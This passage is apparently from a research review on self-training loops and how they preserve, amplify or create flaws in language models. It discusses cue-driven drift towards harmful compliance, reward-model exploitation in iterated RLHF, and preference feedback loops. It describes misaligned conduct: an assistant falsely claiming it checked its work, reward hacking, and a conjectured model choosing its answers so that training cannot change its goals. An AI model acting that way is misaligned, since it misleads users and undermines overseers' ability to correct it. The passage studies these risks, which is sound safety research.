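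The contrast was clearer on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. Liao and colleagues found that majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver checking the answers raised it to 78.5%.

The interpreter and the solver apply rules that training cannot change, so their results are outside data. But a language model still has to translate each solution into something the tool can check. If the translation contains the same error about the question as the solution, the tool will correctly carry out the wrong calculation and confirm the wrong answer.

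The model that writes the programs also affects how independent the checks are. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 0.9 points when it checked its own solutions and 5 points when a separate coding model checked them. For two larger models, the difference was at most 0.2 points. The separate model was not better at mathematics, so the advantage probably came from its ability to write code.

Giving confirmed solutions extra votes worked better than counting only those solutions. The checker was right only about 73% of the time, so counting only confirmed solutions discarded many correct ones and let the checker's mistakes determine the label.

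## Could a stable point preserve misaligned behaviour?

A performatively stable model can behave badly, because stability requires only that the model fit labels it produced itself. Misaligned behaviour here means conduct that a model's developers did not intend and would correct if they knew about it, such as a coding assistant saying it has checked its work when it has not.

### Why a misaligned model can be stable

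The argument has four steps:

1. A model is performatively stable if no other model fits the labels it produces better.
2. Those labels record what the model does, which may differ from what its developers want.
3. If the labels reproduce an unintended behaviour at its current rate, a model without that behaviour fits them worse.
4. Retraining therefore keeps the behaviour, and the training loss gives no sign that anything is wrong.

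Suppose the assistant makes its false claim in 10% of answers, and the trainer samples unlimited labels from it. The claim then appears in 10% of the labels, and a full refit reproduces that rate. A model that made the claim half as often would be more honest, but its log loss on these labels would be about 0.02 higher.

### Preserving, amplifying and creating a flaw

Self-training could preserve a flaw, amplify it or create it. Each effect needs a different kind of labelling rule.

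| Effect | What the labels must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Contain the flaw as often as the model's answers do | One sampled answer at temperature 1 |
| Amplify | Contain the flaw more often than the model's answers do | Majority vote, if the flaw is the most common answer |
| Create | Favour behaviour that the model almost never showed | A teacher with a cue |

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the difference between preserving and amplifying with an image classifier. Its training data include photos of female health workers that don't show whether the women are doctors or nurses, and two thirds of the labels say "nurse". If the classifier labels new photos with its most likely answer, it labels all of these women nurses, and the next classifier is trained on those labels. If it samples its labels instead, the share of "nurse" labels stays at two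 thirds.

Voting amplifies a flaw only on prompts where the flaw is already the most common answer. With two possible answers and three-sample votes, one refit raises a flaw's probability from 60% to 65%, but lowers it from 10% to 3%. Suppose the flaw has a probability of 60% on one prompt in ten and never appears on the others, so its overall rate is 6%. Repeated refits make the flaw certain on the affected prompts, which raises the overall rate to 10%. The rate then stays at 10% unless training also changes the model's answers to other prompts.

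A cue can create a flaw by repeatedly multiplying the odds of an unlikely answer. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.1%, and the cue fits it 1.5 times as well as it fits any other answer. If that ratio stays the same in every round, each full refit multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by 1.5, and its probability passes one half in the 18th round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that harmless cues can make a safe model misaligned. They suspect a similar process, in which the cue slightly shifts the first few tokens of an answer and repeated training amplifies the shift.

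Chance can also make a rare flaw permanent, because sampling noise eventually turns a probability of 1% into certainty in 1% of runs.

### Two kinds of prompt

Outside data correct a flaw only on the prompts they cover. Suppose the assistant answers chat questions and also carries out agent tasks, in which it uses tools over many steps. It makes its false claim 10% of the time on both. Human reviewers supply 20% of the chat labels, all of them honest. Every other label is a single sample from the model.

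If the two kinds of prompt do not influence each other, each full refit multiplies the error on chat by 0.8. After 20 rounds, about 1% of the initial error on chat remains, while the error on agent tasks is unchanged. The table also shows two cases where the prompts do influence each other.

| Rounds | Chat | Agent tasks, no influence | Agent tasks, half of each change carries over | Both, if the model cannot treat them differently |
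|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 10% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 10% | 5.1% | 1.2% |

A developer who tested only chat would conclude after 20 rounds that the flaw had almost disappeared.

Something similar has happened in ordinary training. Anthropic largely blames gaps in safety training for Claude 4's misaligned behaviour in simulated agent tasks. Most of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless came from standard chat, without agentic tool use. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi quotes a related result from a 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues. After their model had learned to exploit flaws in its coding rewards, safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned on agent tasks. More varied safety training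 was one of three effective remedies. Both cases show that good behaviour in chat need not carry over to agent tasks, though neither involved self-training.

### What shared parameters change

A language model uses the same parameters for chat and agent tasks, so correcting its behaviour on one can change its behaviour on the other. The last two columns of the table show how much this effect could help.

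Suppose the trainer makes small updates with fresh labels, and half of each change on chat carries over to agent tasks. The average update from the model's own sampled labels is zero, so only the human labels move the model in a consistent direction. Once the chat answers are honest, the human labels match them, and the model stops changing on average. It still makes its false claim on about 5% of agent tasks. A full refit on stored labels would reduce the false claims less, because the stored labels for agent tasks record the old behaviour and train the model to repeat it.

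In the last column, the model makes the false claim with the same probability on every prompt. If half the prompts are chat, reviewers supply 10% of all labels, and each refit multiplies the error by 0.9. The flaw disappears more slowly from chat, but it also disappears from agent tasks.

Real models probably fall between these cases. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found that a small gradient step on one mathematics question changed the output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step on another question did. This suggests that training carries over strongly between mathematics questions, but not necessarily between chat and agent tasks.

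Hardt also covers cases where the labels in one context depend on the model's predictions in another. He proves that the initial model stops mattering if each refit shrinks every difference between two models by at least a fixed factor. This condition fails when chat and agent tasks do not influence each other, because refitting does not shrink differences on agent tasks.

### Why a general disposition may not cancel out

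Wilson and colleagues found that the effects of wrong majority votes largely cancelled across a batch. A general disposition, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, would make a model err in the same way on many prompts. If the labelling rule favours those answers, their effects may add up instead of cancelling. This is an inference, since Wilson and colleagues did not measure the gradients of misaligned behaviour.

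Their other results show that shared errors can change the update a lot or very little. Flipping rewards by response length badly misdirected the update, but using a separately trained reward model misdirected it only slightly. The reward model's errors were about seven times as closely aligned across questions as the correct gradients were, yet the corrected cosine between its update and the correct-label update was 0.98. A shared error can therefore persist in a large batch but be too small to change the update much.

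Some evidence suggests that narrow flaws can become general ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the training process of MacDiarmid and colleagues and reported that models that learned to exploit coding rewards also misbehaved in unrelated tests. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a case in which models exploited their rewards without becoming severely misaligned.

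The labelling rule still matters here. With single sampled labels, self-training preserves even a general disposition without strengthening it on average.

### What limits the argument

A neutral stable point does not resist correction. If developers train the assistant on honest agent tasks until its false claims fall to 2%, further self-training with sampled labels keeps the rate at 2% on average. Even a 1% share of honest outside labels on agent tasks would slowly remove the flaw. Preservation becomes lock-in only if the labelling rule pushes the model back towards the flaw.

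By the same reasoning, retraining on sampled labels preserves good behaviour, such as the assistant's honesty in 90% of its answers. A majority vote over three samples on whether to make the false claim would raise honesty to 97% in one round. This argument gives no reason to expect misaligned behaviour to be more stable than aligned behaviour, so the result depends largely on how the model behaves before self-training begins.

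Developers also rarely rely on self-generated labels alone. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how much bias can grow when every round includes new human labels. Suppose human labels make up 20% of each round's new data, and each new model's average bias is within one percentage point of its training data's. The bias then stays within five points of its level in the human data, however many rounds follow. With 1% human labels, the limit is 100 points, which offers no protection. The theorem also assumes that the human labels cover the same mix of inputs as the model's labels, so it does not apply to the agent tasks in the example.

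Developers must also know which behaviour to correct. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that it had no warning of such severe misalignment from its pre-release audits. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its production models over time, which it suspects was due to updated training environments. Outside data may thus reduce a problem, but a developer may not know which problems remain.

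### A test for lock-in

Observing that a flaw persists does not show that the model is locked into it, because a neutral loop also preserves flaws. A better test is to disturb the behaviour and see whether it returns:

1. Run self-training until the rate of the behaviour is steady, measured by a trusted judge on prompts outside the training set.
2. Fine-tune copies of the model on corrected answers until the rate has fallen by different amounts.
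3. Remove the corrected answers and resume self-training with the original labelling rule.
4. Train matching copies for the same number of steps on frozen labels, generated just after the correction.

Freezing the labels removes the feedback. If the flaw still returns, the correction was probably fragile, and feedback is not needed to explain the result. If the flaw returns only when the model keeps producing new labels, the feedback is restoring it.

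The labelling rules should lead to different results. Suppose the model almost always shows the flaw, and the correction lowers its rate to 70% on every prompt. With sampled labels and full refits, the average rate stays at 70%. With majority votes over three samples, it rises to 78%, 88% and 96% over the next three rounds. If the correction lowers the rate below 50%, voting reduces it further. Testing several sizes of correction would therefore show how large a correction must be to stop the loop from restoring the flaw.

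The test also needs several runs. Sampling noise could easily raise the rate in one run even if the loop is neutral, whereas lock-in should bring the flaw back in most runs.

### Could a model favour labels that keep it as it is?

In the examples above, a flaw persists because training copies it or the labelling rule favours it. Training might also reward a model for influencing its own future labels.

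*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training on existing human text "consequence-blind". The text is already fixed, so a model's predictions cannot make it easier to predict. The assumption that the text is fixed only partly holds when a model trains on model-generated text. In self-training, the model's current answers directly determine its next labels.

Research on forecasting describes a similar problem. Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper by McCarthy states this assumption explicitly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when forecasts do affect outcomes, rules that normally reward honesty can reward manipulation instead. Chan also constructs a simple class of rules that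 avoids this for forecasts of two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rule makes the highest-scoring forecast of two outcomes as accurate as desired. No rule can guarantee this with three or more outcomes.

An incentive can exist without affecting what a model learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is "hidden" if the learning algorithm behaves as though it did not exist, and "revealed" if the algorithm would learn to exploit it given enough capacity and experience.

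In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, under squared error. Both average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A has no variance in the next step. This prediction raises the expected loss on B by at least 0.25, but it can lower the total loss over both steps if A's variance would otherwise be above 0.25.

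Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, because each update treats the current data as fixed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed accuracy on B to make A easier to predict, although the loss function had not changed.

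Such an incentive can also show up without selection among learners. In another test, cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately but earned it one point in the next step. A learner designed to consider only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Yet Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its current action tended to match its previous one, which made cooperation look more immediately rewarding than it was.

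Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem in both tests by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, another benefited. This method did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

Self-training with sampled labels creates an incentive to influence the data, because more predictable answers lower the performative risk. Ordinary fine-tuning hides this incentive, but rewarding confidence trains the model directly to act on it. Developers might also reveal the incentive by accident if they ran many self-training loops and kept the models that best fitted their own labels. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but it can be inferred from their experiments with population-based training. Such selection would favour confident models, but an honest model would score no worse than an equally confident dishonest one.

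Oesterheld and colleagues see repeated risk minimization as safer than directly optimizing a forecaster's influence. It leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, but the starting point and training procedure determine which forecast it reaches, rather than a goal such as making outcomes more predictable. Self-training therefore does not inherently select for misaligned behaviour, but it can preserve flaws in the starting model.

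Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewards. If a model had its own goals and recognized that its answers would become training labels, it could choose answers that protect those goals from change. This is conjecture, and the results on scoring rules and hidden incentives neither show that self-training produces such a model nor rule it out.

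## What do experiments show about misalignment under repeated self-training?

In one set of experiments, models that had refused harmful requests usually complied after label-free self-training. The researchers did not test whether the self-training loop would keep the models compliant. In related experiments, users, reward models or a second generator also respond to the outputs, and the results depend heavily on how much outside data the loop receives.

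### Harmless cues and a safe start

Abdel Sadek and colleagues began with two open 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write 20 harmful requests on topics such as weapons, crime and hacking. Both models refused or answered safely, although one of Phi-4's answers listed household objects for self-defence.

The model was trained only on these requests and its own answers. Each update used one answer, and the updated model became the teacher for the next request. In the off-policy form, the distribution map D(θ) therefore pairs a fixed set of requests with the answers the current model gives when given the cue.

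Two of the cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", contain no harmful request. Before training, adding either one to a request left compliance about the same or lowered it. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

The researchers measured the effect on two benchmarks that contain none of the training requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe questions, and a judge model decides whether each response complies or refuses. StrongREJECT has 313, and a judge model scores the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench.

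| Training | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful requests, "Excellent", off-policy | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful requests and 15 random harmless prompts, "Excellent", off-policy | 90% | 72% |
| Same mixture, on-policy | 75% | 14% |
| Specially selected harmless prompts, "Excellent", off-policy | 70% | 83% |
| Specially selected harmless prompts, "Excellent", on-policy | 70% | 53% |

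The owl cue had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. On-policy training on the harmful requests had a weaker but still large effect, with compliance between 47% and 57% for "Excellent". The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same.

The change took little training. The models in the second row had gone through the 20 requests four times (Phi-4) or six times (Qwen3), or 80 and 120 updates respectively. Their scores on school mathematics and following instructions did not fall, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have missed the change.

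### Why the changing teacher matters

Two control runs indicate that feedback caused the drift. In one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned the original models on the original teacher's answers. In the other, they ran off-policy self-distillation with the teacher frozen. Compliance did not rise in either run.

A cue can lower compliance at first and raise it later. To see one way this could happen, suppose a model refuses 70% of the time, complies in an ordinary way 29.9% of the time, and complies with an unusually enthusiastic opening 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that the cue fits the ordinary compliant answers half as well as it fits refusals, and the enthusiastic ones 1.5 times as well.

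Adding the cue lowers total compliance from 30% to 18%. Repeated full refits lower it further, to about 2%, while enthusiastic answers slowly become more common. In the 17th round, they outnumber the refusals. With a frozen teacher, compliance would stay at 18%.

The experiment doesn't establish that this happened, because the updates may instead have changed how the models respond to the cue. But the trained models differed from the originals mostly in the first few tokens of their answers, which is where an effect on openings would appear.

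### Harmless prompts and friendly users

Harmless prompts do not usually seem to start the drift. In preliminary runs, Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw no misalignment from random harmless prompts, though they give no figures. To find harmless prompts that did cause it, they estimated how a training step on each candidate would change the model's answers to a separate set of harmful questions. They kept the prompts that would move those answers most towards the answers of an already misaligned model.

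The model never trained on a harmful request in these runs, but the prompts were selected using harmful questions and a misaligned model. The result shows that such prompts exist, but not that a developer would often pick them by accident.

The same scores did not work well as a safety filter. Training on the 20 lowest-scoring prompts lowered Qwen3's compliance from 31% to 28% off-policy and 23% on-policy, but raised Phi-4's from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy. Prompts chosen to be safe should raise compliance no more than random ones do, so the preliminary finding about random prompts may not hold for Phi-4.

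In a more realistic version, a second model played a friendly user. It commented on each answer in on-policy training, and in off-policy training it said beforehand what kind of explanation it liked. Although it was instructed to accept refusals, Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55% on-policy and 64% off-policy.

The on-policy user also had instructions to give only positive feedback, so it praised refusals early and would praise unsafe answers later. These runs therefore do not show what would happen with users who object to harmful answers.

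The effect grew with model size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy training with "Excellent" on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. Smaller models complied more often to begin with, so they had less room for an increase. The researchers suggest that larger models also respond more strongly to a cue, so self-distillation has a larger shift to copy.

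### A peak, not a proven resting place

The reported compliance rates come from the most misaligned usable version of each model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded versions that produced broken text in more than 5% of answers, then chose the remaining version with the highest combined score on a held-out part of the two benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to measure how far the drift can go, but it does not show the typical outcome after a fixed amount of training.

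With longer training, the models eventually produced broken text, such as repetitions of the cue, so the compliant state was temporary. The paper reports no test of partly correcting a compliant model and then resuming training, so it provides no evidence of lock-in.

If the experimenters restored the model's refusals and resumed training with the cue, the model would probably drift again, because it drifted from a safe start the first time. This second drift would show that the labelling rule drives the model away from safety, but not that the loop returns to a particular misaligned state.

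### Losing part of the audience

Self-training can also strengthen a bias the model already has. In the self-consuming performative loop of Wang and colleagues, the map combines a mix of user groups with answers sampled from the current model. The researchers changed the mix on a fixed schedule to imitate users leaving.

In the main task, models continued news articles. Each round used 5,000 examples, and the share of left-leaning articles, the disadvantaged group, fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. A classifier then labeled the political leaning of the models' continuations of 1,000 test articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. An unbiased model should produce right-leaning text about 50% of the time.

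When Llama-3.1-8B continued training from its latest weights on its own text, this figure rose from 56% to 71%. With human-written text and the same shift in groups, it rose only to 60%. Restarting from the base model each round reduced the difference, giving 65% with self-generated text and 61% with human-written text.

The shrinking left-leaning audience may have contributed little to the growing bias. In runs with Llama-2-7B, the right-leaning share of articles rose from 58% to 74% when the left-leaning share of prompts fell, and to 75% when that share stayed constant and the prompts were new each round. Most of the amplification in these runs seems to come from training on self-generated text. The paper is inconsistent about whether left- or right-leaning articles were more common at the start, which makes it harder to say where the bias came from.

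An exact refit to sampled text would preserve the bias on average, but these runs made five passes over a limited sample each round, which is far from an exact refit. The test also scored each model's most likely continuation, so a modest change in probabilities could produce a larger change in the score.

Not every loop amplified the bias. Wang and colleagues also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. When they chose the better answer by text quality alone, the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63% to 61%. In a mathematics task, the gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, but overall accuracy fell, so the smaller gap was not much of an improvement.

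Keeping old data slowed the growth of political bias but did not reverse it. The proposed remedy generates several answers to each prompt and scores them for fluency and similarity to a human-written continuation. It then includes more high-scoring answers to prompts from the disadvantaged group. On the news task, this worked better than four alternatives. The comparison with human text brings in outside data, which probably explains some of the remedy's success.

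### Reward models that learn from the policy

Flaws can also persist in iterated RLHF, even though every round includes outside data. The map here takes a reward model to data consisting of answers from the language model trained against it (the policy) and judges' comparisons of those answers.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter judge model. Each round provided comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

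In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, even though the learned reward stayed high. With retraining, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive true score over the same range by the fourth round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though most methods gained little after the third round.

For policies that kept their latest weights, the average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their answers had also become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. This is a clear case of preservation, although the flaw persisted in the policy's weights while the judge's standards did not change. The remedy is to pool the comparisons and restart the policy each round.

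Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that standard training omits part of the policy's gradient. A policy's current answers affect its score directly and also by changing the next reward model, which is a form of steering. Standard training includes only the direct effect.

They prove that a policy that accounted for both effects would maximize

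effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y),

where r is the current reward and I describes how training on the answer would change the reward model's parameters. The vector g describes how the policy's average reward responds to those changes. The proof assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which is generally untrue of neural networks.

A simpler approximation replaces the second term with −c(r − U), where U is the answer's true value and c depends on how strongly the answer affects the reward model. If c is 0.5, an answer with a reward of 8 and a true value of 3 gets an effective reward of 5.5. An answer with a reward of 6 and a true value of 7 gets 6.5, so the better answer now scores higher.

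Steering discourages exploitation here, unlike in confidence-based self-training, because the next reward model learns from judgments of true value. If an answer's reward is inflated, it is likely to fall.

In a small simulation with a known true value, standard training first approached the best answer and then moved away from it, while the corrected version converged to it. This problem was most likely to occur when the reward model was too small to represent the true value, and larger reward models reduced it substantially. The simulation kept only the latest 50 examples, so its results do not contradict the gains that Wolf and colleagues found from retraining on pooled data.

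Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds and had a judge model compare the resulting answers on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The corrected version beat standard training 440 to 256, with 121 ties, but its correction used the same source of preferences that labelled the training data. A version that estimated the correction from the last two reward models beat standard training 242 to 201, with 374 ties. These results suggest a modest benefit from the correction but do not show that standard training collapsed in the language model.

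### Preferences that follow the outputs

Human judges may change too. In the loop of Wei and colleagues, the preferences of the users who choose the training data also move towards what the model produces. If P* is a fixed reference distribution, the next model is

πₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λ · (outputs chosen by users from πₜ).

The users' preferences then move a step towards the average features of πₜ₊₁, so the loop's state includes both the model and its users.

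Suppose a model produces style A 60% of the time and style B 40%, and its users initially like both equally. If their preferences never changed, their choices would leave the model at 60%. With the second change, users' preferences first move halfway towards the model's current mix each round, and their choices then multiply the odds of A by e raised to the difference between their preferences for A and B. The model goes from 60% to 62%, 66%, 72% and 78% over four rounds.

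Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, for every output there is an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it. If no other output has the same features, the loop returns to this equilibrium from any state close enough to it. This proves lock-in, but only for an idealized model with exact refits.

With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any start. The proof requires

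λ[2e²ˢ(2 + e²ˢ) + 4se⁴ˢ] < 1,

where s is how sharply users choose. This condition is much stricter than necessary. At s = 0 users choose at random, so the loop converges for any λ below 1, but the formula requires λ to be below 1/6. At s = 5, the value in the main experiments, it allows the model to supply only about one label in ten billion.

The experiments ran an image generator with ten kinds of picture for 20 rounds. When the model supplied all the data and simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%; cats came to dominate instead when users initially preferred cats. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds remained close to equally common in both runs.

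These runs barely tested changing preferences, because users moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs each round. After 20 rounds, their initial preference still had a weight of 82%, so a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have produced much the same result. The runs with reference data were also far outside the theorem's limit, so their similarity supports the idea of a single equilibrium but doesn't test the proved threshold.

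As a remedy, Wei and colleagues choose the lowest-cost mix of reference data that keeps selected kinds of output above a minimum share. In one test, they tried to keep each of four kinds above 8%. Evenly distributed reference data failed when it made up half of the training set but succeeded at 80%, which cost 65,600 units. The designed mixture succeeded at 33% and cost about 44,000 units.

### When two models share their data

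Outside feedback can also have the wrong effect when models train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models, each of which can train on real data, outputs from either model, and outputs that people have selected. Each model's distribution map therefore depends on both models' parameters.

They extend the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues to this case. If both models have the same factor εβ/γ, the extended theorem guarantees convergence for any order of updates when that factor is below ¼. For one model, the limit is 1. More real data makes both maps less sensitive, so the condition is easier to meet.

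Zhang and colleagues then calculate how the stable point changes when one model receives more human-selected data. The change depends on the data's direct effect and on the exchange between the models, which transforms that effect and can turn an improvement into a loss.

Suppose people's selections make the first model's answers more helpful by 2 units and less accurate by 1, and the developer values both equally. The direct effect is a gain of 1. Now suppose the second model copies 80% of each change in accuracy and passes it back to the first, but does not pass back changes in helpfulness. The total loss of accuracy is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5. The total effect is a loss of 3, even though the exchange converges.

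The paper's own example of such a reversal is less convincing because repeated training diverges in it, never reaching the stable point used in the calculation. A simulation with 24 parameters per model gives better evidence. In that simulation, more selected data for the first model improved that model. It also improved the second model when the two influenced each other weakly, but made it worse when they influenced each other strongly.

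The suggested protection is to include enough real data in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the share of real data is above a certain threshold, the change in alignment, compared with training only on real data, is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. A developer who curates data for one model would also need to check other models that train on its outputs.

### Preserved, amplified or created

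The findings fit the three possible effects of self-training to different degrees.

| Study | Effect on the flaw | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Created on the training requests, amplified on the benchmarks | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Amplified by fine-tuning, but not by DPO | None in the main loop |
| Wolf and colleagues | Preserved when the policy kept its weights | Preferences from a fixed judge |
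| Gauthier and colleagues | Amplified in a small simulation | True values of the answers |
| Wei and colleagues | Amplified from an initial preference | Reference data in some runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Made worse by feedback meant to help | Real data and human selections |

The first row lists two effects because the models already complied with about 30% of SORRY-Bench questions before training but gave no harmful answers to the 20 training requests. Their later compliance with those 20 requests was therefore new. None of the experiments corrected a flawed model and then resumed the original loop, so only the theorem of Wei and colleagues shows that a loop returns to a flawed state after a disturbance.

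### How far the results reach

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters. Misalignment increased with size among the Qwen3 models, which is a reason to test larger ones, but this trend is not enough to predict how a frontier model would respond. Frontier models also differ in their safety training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only two model families.

The training was also unusually narrow, repeating the same 20 prompts many times. Adding 15 random harmless prompts to five harmful ones did not prevent the drift in most cases, so variety alone may not be enough. But developers usually combine many kinds of training, including examples of safe behaviour, and the study doesn't show how much of that would prevent the drift.

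Compliance is also a limited measure of misalignment. A model can refuse less often without becoming deceptive or acquiring goals of its own, and neither SORRY-Bench nor StrongREJECT tests how it behaves as an agent. Its answers may also be less harmful than the compliance rate suggests. After off-policy training on selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 complied with 83% of SORRY-Bench questions but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT.

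Training with majority votes or confidence rewards can lock a model into wrong answers in mathematics, but none of these experiments measured whether it can also lock a model into misaligned behaviour.
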